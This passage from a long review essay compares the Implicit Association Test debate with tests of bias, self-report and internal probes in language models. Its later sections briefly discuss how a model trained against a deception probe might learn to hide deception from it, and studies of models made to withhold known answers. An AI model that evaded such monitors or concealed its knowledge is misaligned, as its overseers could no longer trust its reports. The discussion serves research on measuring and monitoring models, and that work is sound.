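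Anyone who believes in two attitudes or two systems should expect an indirect measure to help predict behaviour beyond what self-reports predict. Fazio should expect this too, because he thinks an indirect measure picks up a single attitude before people adjust it. Schimmack expects the IAT to add very little, because he thinks it is mostly a poor measure of what people already report.

### The meta-analyses

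In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 research reports covering 14,900 people. IAT scores correlated .27 on average with behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions, while self-reports correlated .36. The two measures together predicted better than either alone. But for behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT predicted better than self-reports. This result became an important practical argument for the test, because it seemed to work best where people had most reason to hide their views.

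In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) looked only at race and ethnicity and found weaker prediction. In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) compared their earlier estimate for racial IATs, .236, with the .148 that Oswald and colleagues reported. They attributed most of the gap to different rules about which results to include. They also argued that small effects can matter a great deal to a society, which may be true whether a person has one attitude or several.

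These reviews covered very different kinds of outcomes. Oswald and colleagues sorted theirs into six categories, including policy preferences, subtle "microbehaviours" and brain activity. An average over all of these is a poor guide to any one of them.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) had far more data, from 36,071 people in 217 reports. The unique effects on behaviour were .14 for indirect measures and .11 for self-reports. So if two people gave the same self-report but their IAT scores differed by one standard deviation, their behaviour would differ by about .14 standard deviations on average.

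The correlation between IAT scores and behaviour depended much more on a study's design than on its topic. It averaged .37 where researchers had set out to study it, used a standard IAT that closely matched the behaviour, and compared how people treated two groups. It averaged .02 in studies without these features, though the two averages come from only 13 and 6 results. Most of the studies were also far too small to detect a weak correlation reliably. They averaged 166 people per report, and an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10 requires about 780.

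Research on self-reports also shows that matching matters, because a general attitude often predicts a specific act poorly. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* gives an example with an indirect measure. White Americans' implicit scores for Afrocentric hair predicted how much they supported a Black plaintiff in a relevant legal case, even after the researchers controlled for what participants said about such hair.

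In the largest synthesis, *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior*, Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton (2025) analysed 1,108 studies of many kinds of behaviour. After they corrected for bias, implicit measures and self-reports each had a small unique effect, and the effect of self-reports was larger. The results varied widely between studies, mostly for reasons they could not identify.

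Researchers disagree about how to describe effects of this size. According to Schimmack's blog Replication Index, Meissner and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the IAT adds a negligible amount to what self-reports predict. But a negligible improvement in prediction could still matter to the theoretical dispute if it comes from an attitude people did not report.

### Changing the scores

Even if IAT scores predict behaviour, the attitude behind them may not cause it. Fuller (2021), in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, points out that the correlations are consistent with a causal effect but do not prove one. A person's upbringing, for example, could affect both her sorting speed and her treatment of strangers without either affecting the other.

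If implicit attitudes cause behaviour, changing them should change what people do. Forscher and colleagues tested this in a 2019 meta-analysis of experiments that tried to change scores on indirect measures. Some procedures changed the scores, especially those that paired concepts, gave people a goal or taxed their mental resources. But these procedures generally produced trivial changes in behaviour, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour or self-reports.

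This result counts against a strong causal effect but hardly against a weak one. Suppose a procedure lowers people's indirect scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of change alters behaviour by 0.15 standard deviations. Behaviour would then change by only 0.045 standard deviations, and an experiment would need more than 7,000 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. Most of the experiments also lasted a single brief session and aimed at short-term change. Some may have altered how people did the test without changing their attitudes. This is a particular concern with procedures that strain mental resources.

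One contributor to The Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?* adds that it is hard to change behaviour by changing attitudes, whether the attitudes are implicit or explicit.

### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) ran one with 2,114 White Americans for *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes and discriminatory outcomes*. The 13 collaborators included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the sceptical 2013 meta-analysis; Eric Uhlmann, who co-wrote the more favourable one from 2009; and Michelangelo Vianello, who had defended the IAT against Schimmack.

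Participants in the study completed four indirect measures of racial attitudes, four self-report measures and four laboratory tasks that could reveal discrimination. The indirect measures were the standard race IAT, a single-category IAT with only Black faces, evaluative priming and the Affect Misattribution Procedure. One of the laboratory tasks was a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to pass to a partner. The experimenter then increases the amount, and the partner can share the proceeds or keep them. A player who passes less to Black partners than to White ones is treating the two groups differently and may earn less as a result.

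Axt and colleagues estimated latent factors for the indirect measures, the self-reports and the behaviour, and repeated the analysis under many reasonable analytic choices. The indirect measures explained about 2.5% of the variance in behaviour beyond what self-reports explained, while self-reports explained about 45%. So even on race, where the 2009 meta-analysis had found the IAT to be the better predictor, self-reports predicted behaviour much better.

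Both percentages refer to the latent factor behind the four tasks, which leaves out most of what people did in any one task. The race IAT's raw correlations with the four tasks, reproduced in Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence*, were much weaker at .03, .14, .05 and .11, so the IAT explained at most 2% of the variance in any task. The tasks had weak internal reliability, so no measure could have predicted them well.

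The laboratory setting may also explain part of the advantage of self-reports. People can control their choices in a laboratory game about as easily as their answers to a questionnaire, and someone who wants to seem fair may adjust both. Her answers would then match her choices more closely, but neither would show what she does when nobody is watching. Axt and colleagues agree that the next step is to study organisations where people are accountable for their decisions.

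In their abstract, they describe the results as open to both optimistic and pessimistic interpretations. An optimist can point out that adding a second kind of measure improved the prediction of behaviour in a large study designed partly by sceptics. Whether this is evidence of a second attitude depends on why the prediction improved.

### Why a second noisy measure helps

A second measure can improve a prediction even if it measures exactly the same thing as the first. Suppose two women both rate their warmth towards a group at 6 out of 10, but one feels a little cooler than that and rounded up, while the other feels a little warmer and rounded down. An IAT that reflects the same feelings, but with different errors, gives some evidence of which woman feels warmer. It therefore helps to predict their behaviour, even though it measures only the attitude they were both trying to report.

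The example below shows the size of this effect. In it, people have a single attitude that correlates .50 with both their behaviour and their IAT scores, and only the accuracy of the self-report varies.

| Correlation between self-report and the attitude | Variance in behaviour explained by self-report alone | Extra variance explained by the IAT | Unique effect of the IAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | 9.0% | 2.8% | .18 |
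| .80 | 16.0% | 1.0% | .11 |
| 1.00 | 25.0% | 0.0% | .00 |

If the IAT and the self-report measure the same attitude, the IAT adds nothing to the prediction of behaviour only when the self-report measures that attitude without error. With the error of an ordinary self-report, the IAT's unique effect would be about as large as the .14 that Kurdi and colleagues found. We should therefore expect a small unique effect from two noisy measures of one attitude, unless the analysis removes their errors.

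Feraco's (2025) *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes* makes the same point with a simulation. Feraco generated data for 1,000 simulated people whose behaviour depended on one attitude, then added a fairly good explicit measure of it and a worse implicit one. When both were used to predict behaviour, the explicit measure had an effect of .19 and the implicit measure .10, and both effects were statistically significant. A researcher who did not know how Feraco made the data could have reported that each measure captured something the other missed.

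Buttrick, Axt and colleagues had already warned in *Re-assessing the incremental predictive validity of Implicit Association Tests* that this error could affect much of the literature. Most earlier claims of incremental prediction used ordinary regression, which cannot correct for unreliable measures and so can produce many false positives. Buttrick and colleagues recommended structural equation models, which estimate relationships between latent factors.

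The adversarial collaboration used such models, so random error cannot easily explain its 2.5%. But Feraco argues that latent factors can have the same problem. A factor estimated from four questionnaires includes both the attitude and any method variance they share, which makes it an imperfect measure of the attitude even without random error. A factor estimated from indirect tests can then improve on it for the same reason that the IAT does in the table.

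Feraco therefore added a general racial attitude that influences both the implicit and explicit factors. In this model, the general attitude predicted discrimination with an effect of about .15, and the part of the implicit factor unrelated to it had an effect of .09, which was not statistically significant. He concludes that the incremental prediction disappears.

Feraco's criticism is stronger than his alternative model. As printed, the model has to estimate five numbers from the three correlations among the implicit, explicit and behavioural factors: the effects of the general attitude on the implicit and explicit factors, and the effects of the general attitude and those two factors on behaviour. Three correlations are too few to determine all five. For example, a correlation of .41 between the implicit and explicit factors could arise if the general attitude correlated .64 with both,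 or .41 with one and 1 with the other. Unless he used constraints that the printed code leaves out, many other sets of estimates would fit equally well, including some with a larger implicit effect.

The estimates also don't fit well with the idea that one general attitude drives behaviour. The part of the explicit factor unrelated to the general attitude had an effect of about .60, four times that of the general attitude. Most of the prediction would then come from something that self-reports measure and indirect tests don't. It might be a separate explicit attitude, political opinion, or the wish to look fair in both the questionnaires and the games.

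### What two IATs have in common

The collaboration also published an estimated correlation of .41 between the implicit and explicit factors, which is low enough to suggest two different attitudes. Schimmack disputes the estimate in his blog post *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* because it depends on how the model treats the two IATs.

The implicit factor was supposed to represent what all four indirect measures share. But evaluative priming loaded only .08 on it and the Affect Misattribution Procedure .25, so the factor explained less than 1% of the variance in the first and about 6% in the second. In practice, the standard and single-category IATs defined it. In the published model, these two tests correlate only through the implicit attitude, even though they are almost the same task. Yet the model allowed two pairs of self-reports to share variance beyond their common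 factor.

Schimmack had already objected to the same assumption in Bar-Anan and Vianello's model. Caution is one likely source of the method variance that the two IATs share. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used implicit bias test* (Dolan, 2026) reports an analysis of about 109,000 IAT sessions on 39 topics. People's tendency to slow down and avoid mistakes affected their scores more than their automatic associations did. If the same people are cautious in both versions of the race IAT, their scores will correlate for a reason that has little to do with race.

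Schimmack then fitted models with different assumptions to the same data.

| Model | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Published model | The two IATs share only the implicit attitude | The implicit and explicit factors correlate .41 |
| Equal validity | The IAT and the Affect Misattribution Procedure measure the implicit attitude equally well | The factors correlate about .74 |
| Single factor | One attitude underlies all 12 measures, including the behavioural tasks | Inadequate fit (.914) |
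| Single factor with shared variance | As above, but two self-reports, the two IATs and two behavioural tasks may each share something extra | Excellent fit (.994) |

The fit index has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually look for at least .95. Schimmack had to add all three pairs to get the improvement in the last row, so it does not come from the IATs alone. All three pairs are plausible, but he found them by looking for where the simpler model fitted badly, so a new sample would test the model more fairly.

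He defends the assumption that the tests are equally valid by comparing how well they predict behaviour. If the IAT measured racial attitudes much better than the Affect Misattribution Procedure, it should also predict discrimination better, but it did not. The Affect Misattribution Procedure correlated .06, .19, .04 and .12 with the four tasks, slightly more on average than the IAT did.

This is a good argument against the published loadings, but it does not establish that .74 is right. In Schimmack's earlier analysis, the Affect Misattribution Procedure grouped with self-reports, so giving it more weight brings the implicit factor closer to the explicit one. If the procedure partly measures deliberate judgements, it could also predict deliberate choices in a game without being a better measure of automatic attitudes.

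Some evidence also suggests that variance in IAT scores reflects more than the test method. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared indirect tests using data from over 100,000 people and 250 outcomes. The single-category IAT predicted the outcomes best and added the most to other predictors. But the comparison did not include the Affect Misattribution Procedure, so it cannot settle the point on which Schimmack's estimate depends.

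Even his estimate is hard to reconcile with a strict one-attitude theory. Its 95% confidence interval runs from .56 to .92, which excludes a perfect correlation, and he acknowledges that his model is inconsistent with the two factors being identical. The factors share about 17% of their variance if they correlate .41 and about 55% if they correlate .74. The same 2,114 people therefore appear to have either two largely separate attitudes or two closely related ones, depending on an assumption about two similar tests.

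### Spontaneous behaviour

Too many theories are consistent with the overall amount that indirect measures add to self-reports in predicting behaviour for it to decide between them. A more distinctive prediction is that indirect measures should predict behaviour best when people act without much control. If an IAT captures an automatic reaction, its scores should be more closely related to a person's posture or tone of voice than to a considered hiring decision.

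The meta-analyses mostly don't support this. Kurdi and colleagues found that IAT scores were related about equally to behaviours that people can easily control and to ones they cannot. Phipps and colleagues tested several conditions, including conscious control and concern about appearances, and found few systematic differences. But the studies being compared also differ in many other ways, and small, noisy studies could hide a real difference.

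Axt and colleagues compared people within a single study and found some evidence that indirect measures predict behaviour better for participants with less executive function (the ability to hold back an impulse and keep a goal in mind) and for those less motivated to control prejudice. Such people should be more likely to act on a first reaction. The finding is hard to explain if everything that indirect measures capture and direct measures don't is error, because error should not predict behaviour better in one group than another. But Fazio's single-attitude theory also predicts this finding.

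In the 2009 meta-analysis, the IAT and self-reports both predicted behaviour better when they were more highly correlated. Greenwald and Banaji later suggested that implicit attitudes may affect behaviour by shaping what people consciously think, which would explain why the IAT predicts better where the two agree. A simpler explanation is that both measures capture some attitudes, such as political ones, better than others. In the much larger data of Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton, only the unique effect of self-reports clearly grew with the agreement between the measures, which gives little support to Greenwald and Banaji's suggestion.

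## How far tests of language models resemble the human measures

The most literal way to extend this dispute to language models is to give them a word association test. Researchers look at which words a model pairs rather than how quickly it answers, because its response time depends mostly on the length of the answer and the hardware. In one common version, they give the model words such as "peace", "violence" and "joy" and ask it to write "Black" or "White" after each. In a separate prompt, they ask whether it agrees with the stereotype. Researchers usually call the first result implicit bias and the second explicit bias, although, as with the IAT, the tests can't show everything these names imply.

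### Stereotyped pairings and stated views

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both kinds of test on six stereotypes. In the word test, a model had to fill the two blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family" from a shuffled list of, for instance, five men's and five women's names. It scored 1 if both choices fitted the stereotype and 0 otherwise. For the self-report, the researchers put the groups themselves in the blanks and asked the model how far it agreed with the sentence. "Agree" and "strongly agree" scored 1. Averaged over the six models, the scores were:

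| Stereotype | Word test | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | .92 | .32 |
| Gender and career | .77 | .15 |
| Disability | .73 | .09 |
| Age | .67 | .01 |
| Gender and science | .62 | .05 |
| Race | .36 | .01 |

The gap between the columns looks like the human one, but the two scores have different baselines. A model that answered "neutral" to every question would score 0 on the self-report. On the word test, a model that picked two names at random would score .28, and one that always picked a name from each group, in random order, would score .50. The .36 for race is therefore not a clear sign of bias. The .92 for occupations is far above chance, but the researchers took the occupations from American labour statistics, so a model could score highly just by knowing which jobs men mostly do.

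Zhao and colleagues also tested Llama base models, which have not had alignment training, the extra training developers use to make a model helpful and harmless. As model size increased from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), self-reported bias fell to .03 and the word-test score rose to about .72. They then gave two small models alignment training and tested them every 100 steps. Self-reported bias fell almost to zero, while the word-test score stayed within a narrow range.

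The rise with size could occur because larger models are better at analogies, since the word test is a kind of analogy puzzle with a stereotype as its obvious solution. The training experiment avoids this problem because each model stayed the same size throughout. But its result may not hold for large models. The aligned version of the 405-billion-parameter model averaged .21 on the self-reports, compared with .03 for the base version.

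### Why alignment training might raise the word-test score

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B using 9,232 prompts of two kinds, closely matched in length and wording. One kind asked the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", and the other asked how far it agreed that black is related to "revolver". The aligned model endorsed the stereotype in 8% of the direct questions, and the base model in 50%. But when asked to pair words, the aligned model made the stereotyped pairing 91% of the time and the base model 64%, where random choices would give 50%.

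When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's figure fell to 38.5%. When they instead made clear that the words meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, about the same as in the original test. The aligned model therefore seemed to treat "black" and "white" as colours unless the prompt made clear that they referred to race.

To check this, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts in the smaller Llama 3 8B and inserted them into a new prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Activations from the aligned model shifted the answer towards colour, by almost exactly as much as when the original prompt had mentioned colour explicitly. Activations from racial names shifted it strongly towards race. In the base model, neither answer gained much over the other.

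They concluded that alignment training had taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes when it recognises that race is involved, but had also made it less likely to recognise race in an ambiguous prompt. If so, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. To test this, they replaced the model's activations for "black" and "white" during the pairing test with activations for the same words in the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97% to 71%, and the replacement worked best in the model's early layers.

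This is better evidence than a gap between two scores, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and the output changed with it. But replacing activations can also disrupt a model more generally, which would push its choices towards 50%. The finding also makes it less clear what the word test measures. If the aligned model processes "black" as a colour, the word's association with guilt may come more from phrases such as "black mark" than from any association with Black people. The human tests have a similar problem, since people's reactions to particular faces can differ from their feelings about the group.

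### Stated intentions in 11 models

Neither of these studies tests whether a model's self-reports and its pairings are correlated. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to test this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using 11 models and four tasks, including a word-sorting test on six stereotypes. Before sorting the words, a model rated statements such as "I intend to follow unbiased categorisation consistently" from 1 to 7. In other runs, the statements were about a different strategy, "fast intuitive categorisation". Each model had 54 runs, with 27 combinations of settings and opening instructions for each strategy. The average correlation between a model's stated intention and how well its sorting fitted the strategy in question was −.59.

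Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a prejudice make it stronger. But most of the correlation comes from the scoring, which counted low bias as a good fit to the unbiased strategy and high bias as a good fit to the intuitive one. Suppose a model's sorting scores .9 for stereotyping in every run, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model rates its intention to be unbiased at 7 and its intention to be intuitive at 4. Its fit scores are then .1 for the unbiased strategy and .9 for the intuitive one, so the correlation between intention and fit is −1 even though its bias never changed.

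The researchers' own plots show this pattern, with one cluster of points for each strategy and no smooth trend within the clusters. The researchers also compared matched pairs of runs using the original bias scores, and found that a stronger preference for the unbiased strategy went with slightly more bias (a correlation of .16). This is at most weak evidence that preferring the unbiased strategy increases bias.

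They also ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, to see whether a model's statements still predicted its behaviour when the model could no longer see them. The last column below shows how closely behaviour matched between the two kinds of conversation.

| Task | Intention or attitude and behaviour, same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in one and the other |
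|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting confidence in answers | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving way to the user's opinion | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Taking risks in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Sorting words | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The −.66 for word sorting is no more informative than the −.59. In the separate conversations, the sorting task mentioned neither strategy, so the researchers scored the same behaviour in both directions. Stated intentions and behaviour still differ in level, since models say they intend to sort without bias and then produce stereotyped pairings, whether they do both in one conversation or in separate ones.

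In the test of giving way to the user, the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Models judged 52 moral dilemmas, and after each judgement the user suggested the opposite answer. Models changed 55% of their answers when they had not been given a questionnaire, 43% after a questionnaire about deferring to the user, and almost none after one about independent judgement. Even a general personality questionnaire, which mentioned neither independence nor deference, reduced the figure to 17%. The correlation of .47 therefore arose mostly because the questionnaire was still in the conversation.

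Agreement on confidence held up better, but three models accounted for much of it. Their correlations in separate conversations were between .86 and .97, while seven of the other models had correlations of .15 or below. A researcher who tested only those three would think that models' self-reports about confidence are excellent.

### Outputs on both sides

All these comparisons are between one kind of model output and another. When a model rejects a stereotype and then pairs words in line with it, its behaviour is inconsistent with its statement, but this does not show that the model has an internal state which the statement misreports. Sun and colleagues did read activations, but used them to explain the pairings and did not compare them with the model's answers about itself.

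Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, doubt that the human distinction between implicit and explicit bias applies to models. (They use "probe" for any test of bias, including an ordinary prompt.) In people, the distinction depends partly on some responses being more automatic and harder to control than others. A model may have just as much control over a word pairing as over a rating. If it suppresses bias only in the rating, the reason may be that developers trained it on questions that resemble the rating.

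Morehouse and colleagues still think it useful to distinguish direct tests from indirect ones, because a model can more easily detect what a direct question is testing. They also cite evidence that bias in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, does not correlate with bias in the tasks that use them. A word-association test is therefore a poor substitute for examining the model's internals.

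### How a probe differs from an IAT

A probe measures a model's internal activations. Like the IAT, it does not depend on asking directly about the property in question, but the two have little else in common.

An IAT measures performance, so a person's caution and skill at switching tasks affect their score. A probe avoids these influences because it can read activations before the model begins its answer. But it can also detect information the model never uses. For example, a model that reads a scammer's letter will probably represent the fact that the writer is lying, so a deception probe might give a high score even if the model is summarising the letter honestly.

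The result also depends on the labelled examples that researchers use to fit the probe. They adjust the probe until it separates examples already labelled as different, whereas the designers of an IAT choose its categories and words but do not adjust the scoring to separate people already known to differ. If the dishonest examples are mostly about money and the honest ones about cooking, the probe may learn to detect talk of money rather than dishonesty. A probe fitted to what a model says about its goals will also tend to match the model's self-reports, while one fitted to the model's behaviour may not.

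A method that needs no fitting can still limit the possible answers. Sun and colleagues' inserted prompt offered only "race" and "color", so it could not have revealed a third meaning. They therefore also had the models describe their own activations in free text. On the pairing prompts, the aligned model gave 74% fewer descriptions involving race than the base model, which supports their first result without relying on the two labels.

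People who know how an IAT works can change their score by deliberately slowing down in one of the pairings. A model cannot alter a probe's score in that way, and rewording its answer will not change activations that the researcher has already recorded. But activations depend on the earlier text, including any passage in which the model considers whether someone is monitoring it. Training is a greater concern, because if developers reward a model for low scores on a deception probe, it may learn to represent deception in a form that the probe misses.

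Random error also takes a different form in language models. A person's IAT score changes considerably from one sitting to the next, but a model that processes the same text twice with the same settings will have practically the same activations, so a probe's score will repeat almost perfectly. This doesn't show that the probe is reliable. A better test of reliability is whether the score stays similar when researchers paraphrase the text or fit the probe to a different set of examples.

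An IAT score of zero at least means that a person responded equally fast in both pairings, whereas a probe's cut-off depends on the examples used to build it. A score of .7 for deception might mean only that the model's activations look more like those from the dishonest examples than those from the honest ones. Researchers therefore cannot compare that score with the model's rating of its own honesty, say 6 out of 7, and conclude that the model is overstating its honesty.

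A probe's main advantage over indirect measures is that researchers can test its direction by steering. Experimenters who changed people's scores on indirect measures could not tell whether they had changed an attitude or only how people did the test. Researchers can add a probe's direction to a model's activations, keep the prompt the same and see whether the output changes. If it does not, the probe has probably found information that the model does not use for that task. If the output does change, the direction can influence it, but the model may still not rely on that direction in normal use, particularly if the effect appears only when researchers add a large amount of it.

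### What the correlation runs across

Suppose a researcher avoids all these problems and finds that a model's self-reports and probe scores correlate at .24, the same as the average for people in the meta-analysis by Hofmann and colleagues. The two correlations would still measure different things, because the human one is calculated across people, while the model one would probably be calculated across prompts or turns of conversation, all from one model.

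In an invented example, three models each have three conversations, and in each conversation researchers record the model's self-reported caution and how cautiously it behaves.

| Model | Stated caution | Observed caution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

Within each model, the correlation between reported caution and cautious behavior is −1, because the model behaves least cautiously when it reports the most caution. Across the three models' averages, the correlation is +1, and pooling all nine conversations gives .80. Someone could therefore use self-reports to choose between the models, but someone monitoring a single model would rank its conversations in reverse order of caution.

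Real data on people show a similar contrast. In Nosek and Smyth's 2007 study of seven topics, the average IAT score for each topic correlated .86 with the average self-report. (The identical figure for Bush and Gore is a correlation across people, within one topic.) Averaging over many people removes most of the random error and all the differences between individuals. The topics on which people as a group show a strong preference on the IAT are therefore mostly those on which they report one. This can be true even if the IAT poorly predicts who holds the stronger preference within each topic.

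Another weakness of a correlation across topics is that it depends on which side of each pair the researcher lists first. For ten of the pairs in Nosek's 2005 study, average scores on the IAT and the thermometer correlate −.28 when each pair is listed so that its average IAT score is positive. Reversing just three of them (Gore/Bush, pro-choice/pro-life and Coke/Pepsi) raises the correlation to .64, although nobody's answers have changed. Correlations across people do not have this problem, since reversing a pair changes the sign of both scores for everyone. The −.59 for word sorting arose in a similar way, from scoring half of the runs in the opposite direction.

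Zhao and colleagues tested stereotypes that have a natural direction, so their data allow a fairer comparison. Across the six topics, average word-test and self-report scores correlate at about .8. Models agreed most with stereotypes about occupations and least with those about race, and the topics fall in much the same order on the word test. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two measures are inconsistent, which is true of the scores' levels but not of how they rank the topics. Across the six models, averages on the two measures correlate at about .6, but among the base Llama models, one score rose with size while the other fell. With so few topics and models, none of these correlations is precise, but they show that even within one paper, whether the measures agree depends on which comparison is made.

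The largest comparison across models found almost no agreement between self-reports and behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, suspected that earlier studies had failed because they used questionnaires designed for people. He wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as adding unwanted disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five traits. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them on the same traits, and three AI models rated all 2,500.

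| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

Random error in the self-reports cannot explain the average correlation of .09, because their internal consistency was at least .93. The human ratings were noisier, but not noisy enough to hide a strong relationship. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness. People and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions did not match those judgments. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the human raters placed it nearly two standard deviations above average. Verbosity is a partial exception, but with only 25 models, the confidence interval for its correlation runs from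 −.18 to .70.

Contreras also measured the same tendencies with a second kind of self-report, which asked models to choose what they would do in a described situation. The models' order on this measure was unrelated to their order on the ratings (−.07). This looks like method variance, so some of the disagreement between self-reports and behaviour may come from the rating format.

The study shows that a buyer who wants the more cautious of two models should not choose by asking them. It does not show that self-reports are uninformative at every level, because all 25 models could correctly describe themselves as more responsive than guarded while the correlations across models stayed near zero. The correlations also do not show whether a single model's statements change when its behaviour does.

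In data from Kocielnik and colleagues, self-reported neuroticism was almost unrelated to risk-taking on the card game from run to run within models. This is unsurprising, since most of the runs differed only in settings such as the random seed, which produce few real differences in personality for either measure to detect. The first IAT experiment similarly had little variation between people, because nearly everyone preferred flowers to insects. Across the 11 models, those with higher self-reported neuroticism took fewer risks on average, with a standardised slope of .63. That result may not hold up, because it was one of eight such comparisons and another was significant in the direction opposite to the prediction.

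Correlations across models are especially difficult with probes. Different models represent information differently, so researchers have to fit a separate probe to each one, and a score of .7 in one model need not mean the same as .7 in another. Most comparisons of probes with self-reports will therefore be across prompts within one model. The closest human counterpart is a correlation within one person across several topics. In the study of gender stereotypes by Rahmani Azad and colleagues, ordinary ratings correlated .52 with IAT scores when compared this way. The .52 is a better benchmark for a probe than .24, although shared knowledge of the culture inflated it.

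Even within one model, the correlation between stated goals and probe scores can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Suppose a researcher uses equal numbers of ordinary requests and requests to play a villain. Within each set, the score for the model's stated goal is unrelated to the probe's score, but both scores average three within-set standard deviations higher for the villain requests. Across all the prompts, the two scores correlate at .69. The probe can tell the two sets apart, but it wouldn't help find an ordinary request on which the model's stated goal was false. To learn about differences within a set, the researcher has to calculate the correlation for each set separately.

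Turns from the same conversation resemble each other, so they are not independent evidence. If half of the variance in each score lies between conversations and the two scores are unrelated, 1,000 turns from 50 conversations estimate their correlation about as precisely as 170 independent turns would. Contreras allowed for such dependence when he identified his five traits, by weighting repeated runs so that each model counted once. Kocielnik and colleagues weighted their averages by the number of runs, which gave the average of −.59 a narrow confidence interval, from −.64 to −.53. Individual models ranged from −.97 to +.08, so that interval is a poor guide to the result for a twelfth model.

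## Errors in probes and in models' self-reports

When a probe and a self-report disagree about a model's goals, researchers have no known correct answer to show which one is wrong. With factual questions, they can check both the probe and the model's answers against the truth, so the effects of bad measurement are easiest to see there.

### Probes and answers about facts

In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that a probe could sometimes find the right answer to a question that the model itself got wrong, and some compared this to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined these disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were small models even then. For GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than the model's answers by less than one percentage point on general yes-or-no questions, 4.5 points on science questions, and about 20 points on a set of true and false statements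 (71.0% against 50.4%). The paper sorted the disagreements into three kinds.

| Kind | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Confident and wrong | Unsure |
| "Deception" | Confident and wrong | Confident and right |
| Heterogeneity | Better on some questions | Better on others |

Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because they did not claim that the models intended to mislead anyone. Of the three question sets, only the one made up of true and false statements produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on that set. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. When a probe was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time, whereas the models were often far too confident. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on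 questions with their correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets.

Later research found a simpler fault that can produce a much larger gap. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and the model scored exactly 50% because it answered "yes" every time. Yet a probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time, even on forms of argument it had not been fitted to.

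Before a model produces a word, it scores every possible next word. The difference between this model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time, so its output already contained most of what the probe found. But "yes" always scored higher, even for invalid conclusions. Moving the cut-off for the score difference raised accuracy to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's ranking was less than one percentage point better than the ranking from the model's own scores.

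This is a disagreement about level, as it was for the students who favoured White people on the IAT but rated both groups equally. GPT-J's 50.4% may have had the same cause, since a model that gave nearly every statement the same answer would score about 50%.

A shifted cut-off cannot explain every gap. Villuri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scores from a model's activations beat its own word probabilities by a relative 40% on factual questions, and moving a cut-off would not change that comparison. They doubt such results, however, because a classifier that saw only ten visible features of the text judged the correctness of models' freely written answers at least as well as the probes did. The probes may therefore have detected what right answers tend to look like.

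A probe might also predict a model's errors only because some questions are hard for every model. In that case, a probe on a second model's activations should predict those errors as well. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this on questions where two models disagreed. Probes on a model's own activations did better than probes on the other model's activations for facts, but not for mathematics.

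Some gaps between probes and self-reports arise because a model withholds what it knows, not because of poor measurement. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted a forensic method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys. When researchers had told or trained models to withhold an answer, the method still picked it out from the models' activations, with recognition scores between .85 and .93. The score fell when researchers removed the knowledge from the models. Liu and colleagues called this kind of disagreement "deception", and it occurs at least in models that someone has made to hide what they know.

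### Asking models how they feel

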